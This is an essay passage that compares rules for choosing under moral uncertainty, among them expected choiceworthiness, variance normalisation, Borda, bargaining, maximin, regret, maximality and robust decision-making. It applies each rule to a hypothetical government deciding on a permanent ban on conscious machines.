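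People can reasonably assign probabilities to moral theories even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

### Comparing stakes between theories

The two columns are on the same scale only because we put them there. A theory based on rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it, but neither theory provides a way to compare how much is at stake under each. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this problem defeated the whole project of weighing moral theories by their probability.

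Suppose one point in the utilitarian column is worth *k* points in the suffering-first column. The expected scores are 60 for the full ban, 48 + 36*k* for the narrow ban and 40*k* for no ban. The narrow ban is best if *k* is between one-third and 12. Without it, the government would have to know whether *k* was above or below 1.5. A good compromise therefore makes the exchange rate much less important, although the rate remains unknown.

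In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) draws on draft work to report that, given moral uncertainty, he would give bads such as suffering about four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. On those weights, settling space would be worthwhile only if it led to at least four to ten times as much happiness as suffering. This is a personal estimate, and someone who prioritizes preventing suffering would choose a much larger number.

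Variance normalisation tries to avoid such estimates by giving every theory equal influence. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) sets out the calculation, which divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, and then weights them by credence as before. The standard deviations in the table are 43.2 and 45.0, so the results are 1.39 for the full ban, 1.91 for the narrow ban and 0.89 for no ban. Multiplying all the utilitarian scores by a million would not change these results, because their standard deviation would grow by the same factor.

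This independence of scale has a drawback when there are only two options. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives every theory the same gap between the two, so the theory with more credence always wins, as it does under the simplest rule. A government that had to choose between a full ban and no ban would choose the full ban, however much good the machines might have done on the utilitarian view.

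The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grant-maker undecided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
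| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and only the first three proposals, variance normalisation favours eradicating the disease. Adding the rat experiments makes it favour cash, although both theories rank the experiments below cash. The score of −50 increases the variance of the first column so much that, after normalisation, the differences between the serious proposals in that column nearly vanish. People could exploit this in a permanent decision by adding a monstrous proposal to the list.

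Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those we can't improve on by one theory's standards without doing worse by another's. This would exclude the rats. Another remedy is to measure the spread over a broad set of decisions, so that a theory has more influence on the decisions that are unusually important by its own standards. This seems better for permanent choices, since otherwise a theory would have no more influence on a decision about every star system than on a decision about lunch. However, Takeshita and colleagues found it too difficult to select a representative set of decisions and used only the options at hand.

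### Theories that only rank options

Some theories only rank options, without scoring them. On such a theory, murder may be worse than lying, and lying worse than telling the truth, but there is no answer to how much worse. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the Borda rule when all the theories are like this. For each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We then weight each score by our credence in the theory and add them up.

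If the government knows only how the two theories rank the three policies, the full ban scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × −2) = 0.4. The narrow ban scores 0, because each theory ranks one policy above it and one below, and no ban scores −0.4. The rule recommends the full ban because the rankings don't show that the narrow ban is nearly as good as each theory's top choice by that theory's standard.

Suppose someone then proposes a second narrow ban, which both theories rank just below the first. The full ban's score rises to (0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × −3) = 0.6, but the original narrow ban now scores 1 on both theories and wins. Adding an inferior policy that nobody would adopt has therefore changed the permanent choice. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda rule seems to turn rankings into quantities. It treats each step down a ranking as equally large, though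 the theories contain no information about the size of the steps.

The Borda rule can still be useful for combining different kinds of theory, because we can normalise its scores and add them to those of the other theories. But relying on it for a permanent choice would be risky unless adding or removing similar options left the result unchanged.

### Fanaticism

Expected choiceworthiness has another problem when theories differ enormously in scale. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are trapped in the left-hand one. The robot's designers give it a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. The remaining 0.01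 is in a theory with an absolute duty to save anyone in immediate danger, which scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The expected scores are

- left room: (0.99 × −1) + (0.01 × −10,000) = −100.99;
- right room: (0.99 × −2) + (0.01 × −1,000) = −11.98.

The robot goes right because of a theory with a credence of 1 per cent. This is fanaticism, in which a theory with hardly any credence determines the choice because the stakes would be so large if it were true.

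Permanence makes fanaticism much more likely. Suppose a government has a credence of 0.999 in a view that counts only people alive today and 0.001 in total utilitarianism. A ban does 1,000,000 units of good on the first view, and 10,000 units of harm for every year it lasts on the second. Over 50 years, the expected harm is 0.001 × 10,000 × 50 = 500, far less than the expected good of 999,000. The expected harm exceeds the expected good after about 100,000 years. Over a million years it reaches 10 million, and the government should reject the ban.

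This happens because the stakes grow with time on one view and not on the other. If they grew at the same rate on both, making the ban permanent would leave the balance unchanged. But many moral views give little or no weight to people in the distant future, while total utilitarianism gives them full weight. Bostrom estimated that each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. Someone with a credence of one in 10³⁰ in a theory that counts those lives in full would still have to treat a century's delay as an expected loss of 100 million lives.

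Several theories might also imply enormous stakes but opposite choices. The decision would then depend on whether one of them had a credence of, say, one in a million or two in a million, which nobody could judge.

Szabo and colleagues propose two rules that are less prone to fanaticism. The trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the credence at each extreme and averages the rest. The highest median rule orders each option's scores from lowest to highest, takes the score at the midpoint of the credence, and picks the option where that score is highest. In the robot case, the midpoint score for each option is the utilitarian one, so the robot goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that the median rule is never fanatical, but it can ignore too much. The midpoint scores for the government's three policies are 100, 80 and 0, so the government would impose a full ban, just as it would if total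 utilitarianism had no credence. Both rules also require the theories to share a scale.

Variance normalisation would give a theory with a credence of 1 per cent only about 1 per cent of the influence. Szabo and colleagues object that some differences in scale are real, since international law, for example, forbids torture even to prevent a catastrophe. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention two other responses that people have given to similar puzzles about uncertain facts. One is to put an upper limit on value, and the other is to allow a credence of zero in claims that are outlandish enough. An upper limit would stop the stakes from growing without end as the future gets longer, but its supporters would have to say what the limit is.

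Every way of avoiding fanaticism seems to have a drawback. Newberry and Ord cite a proof by Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty about facts must have one of three faults. It is reckless in the fanatical way, it is so timid that it rules out a tiny extra risk however large the gain, or it sometimes ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Fanaticism is therefore a reason to distrust an expected-value argument for a permanent commitment when the argument depends on a tiny credence, but it doesn't show that people can safely ignore improbable theories.

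### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and doing what that parliament would decide. A theory gets no extra seats for claiming higher stakes, which removes the usual source of fanaticism. Bostrom thought the metaphor might point in the right direction, even if it wasn't exactly correct.

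In the version Newberry and Ord developed, the delegates negotiate and then vote, expecting a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. For the government's decision, there are 60 suffering-first delegates and 40 utilitarians. If they all vote for their favourite policy, there is a 60 per cent chance of a full ban and a 40 per cent chance of no ban. The suffering-first delegates value this lottery at 60 and the narrow ban at 80, while the utilitarians value them at 40 and 90, so all the delegates have a reason to vote for the narrow ban.

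Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 delegates could impose the full ban and would have no reason to negotiate. A lottery would give them a reason, but it could also select an option that almost everyone opposed. Newberry and Ord therefore stipulate that the delegates believe there will be a lottery, while the option with the most votes actually wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, we can assume they never notice, as real politicians soon would.

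The parliament doesn't always compromise. If the narrow ban were worth only 55 to the suffering-first delegates, they would prefer the lottery and vote for the full ban, which would win.

Its majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories have a third of the delegates each and rank three constitutions in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If they choose between A and B and then compare the winner with C, they end up with C. If they start with B and C, they end up with A. Whoever sets the order of the votes may therefore have more influence over a permanent result than any theory does.

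### Bargaining and the disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the debate with a formula from bargaining theory, the Nash solution. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be an option's scores on two theories, *p*₁ and *p*₂ the credences in them, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ the scores of the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the theories' imaginary representatives failed to agree. The best option is the one with the largest value of

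(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂,

provided that neither theory does worse than at the disagreement point. Changing the scale of either theory makes no difference to which option wins, so we don't have to compare their units.

The formula favours options that do fairly well on both theories. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, the best option on each theory scores 1 on that theory and 0 on the other, and a third option scores 0.7 on both. If disagreement scores 0 on both theories, the formula selects the third option for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

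Real negotiators can usually say what will happen if talks fail. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so we have to choose this disagreement point for them, and our choice can determine the outcome. The table shows the result for the government's three policies.

| Disagreement point | Suffering-first score | Utilitarian score | Policy chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The worst score on each theory | 0 | 0 | Narrow ban |
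| A lottery weighted by credence | 60 | 40 | Narrow ban |
| No ban | 0 | 100 | No ban |
| Full ban | 100 | 0 | Full ban |

If the disagreement point is the present state of affairs, the utilitarian side can veto any change when there is no ban, and the other side can when there is already a full ban. The status quo could therefore become permanent simply because it came first. The first two rows seem fairer, but choosing either still needs a defence.

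The disagreement point can even bring back fanaticism. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.99 ranks giving way as 1 point worse than getting its way, and failed talks as another 1,000 points worse. A rival theory with a credence of 0.01 ranks failed talks as no worse than giving way. The formula gives the rival everything it favours, because the first theory has so much more to lose from disagreement.

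The formula also does not distinguish between sharing something and gambling for it. Suppose that on each theory the value of the galaxies is proportional to the share used as that theory recommends. Under the formula, dividing them 60 to 40 is then exactly as good as a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of using them all in one way and a 40 per cent chance of using them all in the other. People who want to divide their donations between two causes rarely think it would be just as good to toss a weighted coin for the whole amount, and the coin toss seems even worse when the choice could never be repeated.

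Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a version of bargaining in which each theory's representative starts with a share of a person's resources proportional to that person's credence in the theory. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar proposal for a donor who is unsure which charities to support. Sharing works well for money, and perhaps for star systems, but it doesn't help with a ban that has to apply everywhere.

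In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call the question open.

### Packages of commitments

Bargaining works best when people consider several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under total utilitarianism, killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, but giving the money to reduce the risk of extinction is far more important. Under common-sense morality, helping the homeless is slightly better, but not killing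 is far more important.

If Jenny applies the formula to each decision separately, with the worst scores as the disagreement point, the result is that she should toss a coin for each. If she applies it to both as one decision, the result is that she should let the two die and give the money to reducing the risk of extinction. She then follows each theory on the matter that is most important by that theory's standard.

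The same could work for permanent commitments. Suppose that on the suffering-first view, a ban on creating miserable minds is worth 9 and keeping people out of space is worth 1. On the utilitarian view, allowing people to settle space is worth 9 and having no ban is worth 1. Deciding each question by a separate coin toss would give each theory an average of 5. Combining the ban with freedom to settle space would give each theory 9.

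Once a concession is permanent, it can't be traded for anything later. If people made the ban permanent first and considered space later, the suffering-first side would have nothing left to gain by giving way on space. People who want such a package should therefore agree on its terms before making any part of it permanent.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see it as a drawback of bargaining that the result depends on how people group their decisions. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer whether two issues are decided together or one at a time, as long as the theories treat them as separate. In practice nobody can consider everything at once, so whoever chooses which issues to bargain over together has considerable power over the outcome.

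### Deciding once or repeatedly

Newberry and Ord see a dilemma. A parliament that takes each decision separately may miss valuable trades and make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series. A single sitting covering all of a lifetime's decisions would avoid this, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried an intermediate method for training AI agents. Each theory has a representative with an equal budget of votes to use over a whole series of decisions, and the system weights those votes by the credence in the theory. They found that tactical voting could defeat a good compromise, because a representative might use its whole budget on an option that its theory favoured only slightly. A permanent commitment could encourage this, since there may be no later decision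 worth saving votes for.

Their method also keeps credences fixed, whereas people's credences change. Suppose the 60 suffering-first delegates are equally likely to have 90 seats or 30 after further reflection. Under majority rule they can get everything they want today but might lose it later, so they have a strong motive to make their policy permanent at once. If they expect a lottery, their average chance of winning later is still 60 per cent, and they gain nothing by hurrying.

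A government that maximises expected choiceworthiness has a reason to keep some room to act on the possible change in credence. With the original scores on a common scale, the narrow ban is worth 84 today. If the credence in the suffering-first view rises to 0.9, the full ban becomes the best policy, at 90. If it falls to 0.3, the narrow ban remains best, at 87. Being able to choose later is therefore worth an average of 88.5, before counting any harm done in the meantime.

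The government can get this benefit without leaving everything open. It wouldn't want to repeal the narrow ban in either case, so it could make that ban permanent now and let later people decide whether to extend it. On these scores, it would regret the narrow ban only if its credence in the suffering-first view fell below one in nine.

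## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A government that weighs moral theories by their probability needs a way to set those probabilities. Its advisers might put the credence in a suffering-first view anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45, with no argument to show which of them is right. This is deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on, or cannot justify, the probabilities or values needed to make a decision.

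The government could use its best guess anyway. The philosopher John Broome advises this for climate policy, saying we should do our best with the probabilities and go on maximising expected value. The main worry, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) set out in *Tough enough?*, is that a policy that is best on someone's best guess can be disastrous on other estimates that the evidence leaves open. The worry is greater for a permanent commitment, because nobody could correct the policy after finding that the guess was bad.

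### One decision under three theories

Suppose a government must decide whether to ban conscious machines permanently, ban them in a way that later generations can revise, or leave the matter open. It takes three theories seriously: a suffering-first view, total utilitarianism, and a rights-based view on which people must not create minds to exploit them and must leave later generations a say in their own laws. The scores in this example are invented.

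| Policy | Theory 1: suffering first (credence 0.25) | Theory 2: total utilitarianism (0.55) | Theory 3: rights-based view (0.20) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permanent ban | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Revisable ban | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Left open | −60 | 100 | 20 |

Total utilitarianism, the most probable theory, favours leaving the matter open. That option also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 44, compared with 31.25 for the revisable ban and 24 for the permanent ban. Under variance normalisation it still ranks first, but only narrowly, with 1.63 compared with 1.60 for the revisable ban and 1.16 for the permanent ban.

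The Borda rule favours the revisable ban. If we count only the policies ranked below each option, the totals are 0.7, 1.2 and 1.1. Subtracting the number ranked above it as well gives the same order.

All these results depend on credences that the government may be unable to defend.

### Unanimity

Under a unanimity rule, a government rejects a policy only if every theory ranks some other policy above it. The rule requires no credences and no comparison of scores between theories, because it uses only each theory's own ranking.

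In the table, unanimity rules out nothing, since each policy is best according to some theory. It would rule out a ban that protected no machines and also stopped useful research, but few serious proposals are that bad. Each further theory the government takes seriously may support a policy that the others count against, so unanimity becomes less useful as the government considers more theories. A government that wanted to make the ban permanent could truthfully say that not every theory counts against it.

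We could instead require only a policy that every theory ranks above a fair lottery. A lottery weighted by credence would give the permanent ban a 25 per cent chance, the revisable ban 20 per cent and leaving the matter open 55 per cent. It is worth −19.5 on the suffering-first view, 65.5 on total utilitarianism and 26.5 on the rights-based view. No policy in the table beats the lottery on all three theories, because both bans do worse on total utilitarianism and leaving the matter open does worse on the other two. In the imaginary parliament of the previous section, the 55 utilitarian delegates would therefore refuse to accept the revisable ban as a compromise, and leaving the matter open would win.

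### Maximin

Maximin selects the policy whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 10 for the permanent ban, 5 for the revisable ban and −60 for leaving the matter open, so a government using maximin would make the ban permanent.

Maximin could do this without credences, but it would need what Szabo and colleagues call level comparisons. It relies on a score of 10 on total utilitarianism being better than a score of 5 on the suffering-first view, and it is hard to see what could make that true. Adding 100 to every suffering-first score would not change what that view recommends. But the worst scores would then be 10, 40 and 20, and maximin would favour the revisable ban.

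Maximin also ignores probable gains. If leaving the matter open were worth a million on total utilitarianism instead of 100, the government would still choose the permanent ban, however confident it was in that theory. Because credences don't count, a very improbable theory can determine the choice. Suppose someone thinks of a fourth theory, with a credence of one in a thousand, that scores the permanent ban at −1,000 and the other two policies at 0. The government would have to switch to the revisable ban. For this reason, Szabo and colleagues consider maximin extremely vulnerable to fanaticism.

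### Minimax regret

A policy's regret on a theory is the gap between its score and the best score any policy gets on that theory. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret across the theories is smallest.

| Policy | Suffering first | Total utilitarianism | Rights-based view | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permanent ban | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Revisable ban | 45 | 60 | 0 | **60** |
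| Left open | 110 | 0 | 20 | 110 |

The revisable ban has the smallest maximum regret because it is never very far from the best option on any theory. Adding 100 to all of one theory's scores makes no difference, since regret depends only on the gaps between scores. But the government still has to compare the sizes of these gaps across theories. If we halve all the suffering-first scores, the largest regrets become 90, 60 and 55, and leaving the matter open now has the smallest.

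The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes closing every AI laboratory for ever, which scores 120 on the suffering-first view, −200 on total utilitarianism and −50 on the rights-based view. Its largest regret is 300, so it cannot win. But it raises the best suffering-first score to 120, and the largest regrets of the original three policies become 90, 115 and 180. The permanent ban, the original policy with a largest regret of 90, now wins. As with variance normalisation, people could exploit this by adding an extreme proposal.

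Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, favour regret because decision-makers don't want a strategy to look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that adding an option should not be able to change the result in this way. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe, but if nobody could have prevented it, there would be no regret in this sense.

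### Maximality

The government could still use credences by considering all the ones it can't rule out. Suppose it keeps its credence in the rights-based view at 0.20, accepts any credence in the suffering-first view from 0.15 to 0.45, and gives the rest to total utilitarianism. The table shows the expected choiceworthiness of each policy.

| Credence in the suffering-first view | Permanent ban | Revisable ban | Left open |
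|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.15 | 20 | 34.75 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 31.25 | 44 |
| 0.35 | 28 | 27.75 | 28 |
| 0.45 | 32 | 24.25 | 12 |

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) discusses the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every credence in the set. The paper applies the rule to uncertainty about consequences, but it works the same way for uncertainty about moral theories. Here it permits all three policies. If the advisers could narrow the range to between 0.15 and 0.30, leaving the matter open would have the highest expected value throughout that range, so it would be the only permissible choice. If they could not rule out any credences, maximality would reject only the options that unanimity rejects.

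Maximality deals with only half of the government's problem. It allows vague credences but still multiplies them by scores, so the theories need a common scale, as they do for ordinary expected choiceworthiness.

Maximality can also permit an option that is never the best. In the table, leaving the matter open is best below a credence of 0.35 and the permanent ban is best above it. The revisable ban is never best, but maximality permits it because neither rival beats it at every credence in the set. Mogensen counts this as a fault. A stricter "liberal" rule would permit only options that are best on at least one credence in the set, which would exclude the revisable ban.

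That exclusion seems hard to defend here. The expected value of the revisable ban stays between about 24 and 35, while that of leaving the matter open ranges from 12 to 60. A government that wanted the highest guaranteed expected value would choose the revisable ban, at 24.25, over the permanent ban, at 20, or leaving the matter open, at 12. Mogensen objects that this rule, a version of maximin, is too pessimistic to be rationally required. He also cites Bradley and Steele's finding that someone who follows it may have to pay to avoid free information. That would make it an odd rule for anyone who was waiting in order to learn more.

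When decisions are made one after another, maximality can permit someone to pass up a guaranteed gain. In a case that Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone is offered two bets in sequence. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the person's credence in the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in that range, so maximality permits refusing the first and then the second. A government following maximality could likewise reject two safeguards in successive years, even though adopting both was certain to do good.

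Mogensen argues that each rival to maximality has faults too, and says he knows of none that is better overall. He doesn't claim that maximality is correct.

### Robust satisficing

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. In the version that Mogensen and Thorstad examine most closely, the circumstances are the probabilities that the evidence allows. The table shows the share of the probability range from 0.15 to 0.45 over which each policy's expected choiceworthiness is high enough.

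| Lowest acceptable value | Permanent ban | Revisable ban | Left open |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 25 | 58% | **93%** | 73% |
| 30 | 17% | 45% | **63%** |

The choice depends on where the government sets the threshold. At 25 it would choose the revisable ban, and at 30 it would leave the matter open. People who mainly want to avoid disaster will want a low threshold, while people who hope for a wonderful future will want a high one, so they could have the same moral dispute again over what counts as good enough.

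The government could instead count how often each policy is best. Leaving the matter open is best on two-thirds of the range, the permanent ban on one-third and the revisable ban nowhere. Mogensen and Thorstad explain the flaw in this method by treating each credence as a voter. If every voter can back only one candidate, similar candidates split the vote. Suppose officials draw up three slightly different ways of leaving the matter open, each a little better than the others on a third of the credences that favoured leaving it open. Each now has 22 per cent of the vote, and the permanent ban wins with 33 per cent. This can't happen if voters may approve of every option that is good enough, as long as the threshold is fixed in advance. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that a voting method without a threshold might be even better.

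A more serious problem is that counting credences seems to treat each one as equally likely to be right, which amounts to assigning probabilities after all. If the government thought every credence from 0.15 to 0.45 was equally likely to be right, its credence would in effect be 0.30. It could then use ordinary expected choiceworthiness, with no need for the threshold, and leave the matter open, which is worth 36 at that credence, against 29.5 for the revisable ban and 26 for the permanent ban.

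Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply, though they aren't sure it will persuade people. The right response to poor evidence may be to have no exact credence. In that case none of the credences is correct, and counting them isn't a way of estimating which one is. They concede that this reply fails when people count possible states of the world, since exactly one of those is actual. A moral realist who counted theories would have the same problem, because at most one complete moral theory can be true.

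Mogensen and Thorstad leave disagreement about values aside, but Lempert and colleagues want robust strategies to do reasonably well by different measures of value too. One way would be to set a separate threshold of acceptability for each moral theory. The theories would not need a common scale, but someone would have to say what counts as acceptable under each one, and a strict utilitarian might accept only the best option.

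### Robust decision-making

Lempert and colleagues developed a practical method, robust decision-making, around the turn of the century. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with Robalino and Lempert's (2000) study of when governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon.

Robalino and Lempert built a computer model in which many different people and firms made energy decisions that affected the economy and one another. They used it to compare a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. They used a single figure where the evidence supported one, such as 280 parts per million for pre-industrial atmospheric carbon dioxide, and a range otherwise. The ranges allowed far too many combinations to test, so a search program picked 1,611 to represent them. They then varied the five factors that mattered most and measured each policy's regret in each possible future.

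They found that the combination could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences varied and either new technologies improved with scale or people learned about them by using them. They also mapped which policy was best for different probabilities of severe climate damage, without deciding which probability was right. The last step is to search the full range of possibilities for cases in which the recommended policy fails and, if there are any, to repeat the analysis with better policies.

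Lempert and colleagues say that the method is meant to show people what their choice depends on and help them think of new options, not to determine the best strategy. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of planners who use their first results on flood walls to come up with different layouts.

New options could also help with a permanent commitment. The revisable ban does worst on the suffering-first view, where it scores 5, because later people might repeal it and allow terrible cruelty. Suppose its drafters permanently ban creating machines in order to torture them and leave the rest open to revision. If this mixed policy scores 40 on the suffering-first view, 50 on total utilitarianism and 40 on the rights-based view, its expected choiceworthiness is 45.5, its worst score is 40 and its largest regret is 50.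 It would then rank first under expected choiceworthiness, maximin and minimax regret, so the government would not have to decide which rule was correct. With different scores the rules might still disagree, but it makes sense to look for such a policy before arguing about them.

Nobody knows how well robust decision-making works for choices like these. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is recent and the consequences of long-term policies have not yet happened, so there is no record of success.

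### Cluelessness

Every rule so far assumes that the government can score its policies under each theory, or at least rank them. This may be impossible for theories that count all the consequences of an action.

Mogensen retells a story from a priest named Max Tremmel. Tremmel's predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral said that, when they were both boys, he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, a plainly good act had terrible consequences that nobody could have foreseen. Most acts probably have some large and unforeseeable effects, and one response is to ignore them, on the grounds that they are as likely to be good as bad.

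Mogensen, building on work by Hilary Greaves (2016), argues that this response is inadequate when we have evidence on both sides and no idea how to weigh it. Malaria nets save children's lives, but they may also increase the population, because more children survive, or reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer. Studies reach different conclusions about which effect is larger, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good. The nets could also change the risk of human extinction very slightly, and because so many future lives are possible, even that change could matter more than all the children saved.

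Mogensen concludes that someone's credences might reasonably be so spread out that, on some of them, giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, has better expected consequences than buying nets. Under maximality, a donor who cared only about total consequences could then give to either.

DiGiovanni (2025) points out in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we are unaware of many of the futures that matter, so we can't assign them even a vague probability. DiGiovanni argues that once we try to allow for these futures, we can't say which of our strategies has the better consequences overall.

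One reason to keep options open when we can't trust the probabilities is that our successors will have thought of possibilities that we haven't. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* suggests that reducing the risk of undesirable lock-ins is good however good or bad we expect the future to be. But delay also has unforeseen effects. It changes who will be in power when the decision is made, what they will already have built, and what they will have grown up caring about.

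Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell, a century's delay would move ten percentage points of probability from a mediocre future to an excellent one, and one point from the mediocre future to a terrible one. Delay is then worthwhile only if the drop in value from mediocre to terrible is less than ten times as large as the rise from mediocre to excellent. If reasonable estimates of that ratio run from 2 to 50, we can't say whether the delay is good or bad, and effects nobody has thought of add to the uncertainty.

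The same objection applies to fixing protections early, so it isn't a reason to do that instead. But it doesn't affect every moral theory equally. If scores in the three-theory table depended on all consequences until the end of time, the suffering-first view and total utilitarianism would both lose theirs. The rights-based view might keep its scores, because it is largely about how we may treat people and machines, and the government would then choose the revisable ban. A theory with a credence of 0.20 would have decided the matter only because the other two gave no scores, which is uncomfortably close to fanaticism.

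### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply is to estimate the long-term effects as well as we can and act on the result. Mogensen calls this the "Naïve Response", but Greaves allows that it may turn out to be correct, in a passage Lewis quotes in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023). Lewis treats cluelessness as having fragile credences, meaning ones that further evidence could easily change. People can still use a fragile credence to decide, but its fragility strengthens the economists' case for waiting, since learning is most valuable to people who might change their minds.

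*Should you go with your best guess?* rejects this interpretation. Someone whose credence is merely unstable has a definite opinion now and expects to revise it, while someone who suspends judgement has found no reason to weigh the considerations one way rather than another. If our credences about the distant future are unstable, the option to decide later is worth a lot, but if we should have no definite credences about it, we may be unable to say whether keeping the option open does more good than harm.

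*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a 2026 reply to DiGiovanni, points out that there is no clear line between problems we understand well enough to trust our best guess and problems we don't. A government can reasonably estimate the effects of a speed limit, and perhaps those of a thirty-year ban on conscious machines, but not those of a million-year ban. Without a clear line, choosing where to suspend judgement may be as arbitrary as picking a number. But many real distinctions have vague boundaries, and the effects of a million-year ban could still be far beyond what we understand well enough to estimate.

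*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* questions what we need to justify a preference. DiGiovanni asks whether we have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would prefer one option. The paper's reply is that we could reach such a verdict indirectly. For example, if advisers with an excellent record on similar questions recommended a delay, we might reasonably follow them without knowing which consequences had persuaded them. We have no such advisers for questions about the next million years, because nobody has a record on them.

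Mogensen and Thorstad consider another indirect argument, that an option which does acceptably in every future people can imagine is more likely to avoid catastrophe in the futures they can't. They are not sure whether to endorse it. The argument would be more convincing if the imagined futures were a fair sample of the possible ones, but nobody can check whether they are.

Other critics accept that our beliefs about the future are extremely vague but deny that maximality is the right way to act on them. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* and *Maximality Is the Wrong Decision Rule for a Vague Representor*, both listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), criticise the rule. A different rule can give a definite answer from the same vague beliefs. In the earlier example, maximality permitted all three policies, while choosing the policy with the highest guaranteed expected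 value favoured the revisable ban. But a critic who adopts a more decisive rule must also accept its faults, such as excessive pessimism.

Finally, people who suspend judgement about the total consequences of an act may still have other reasons for or against it. For example, they can know that a factory opening next year would torture the machines it made, and think this wrong whatever happens in a million years. That is a good reason to ban the factory now, but a much weaker reason to make the ban permanent, because permanence matters mainly in the distant future, about which they have suspended judgement.
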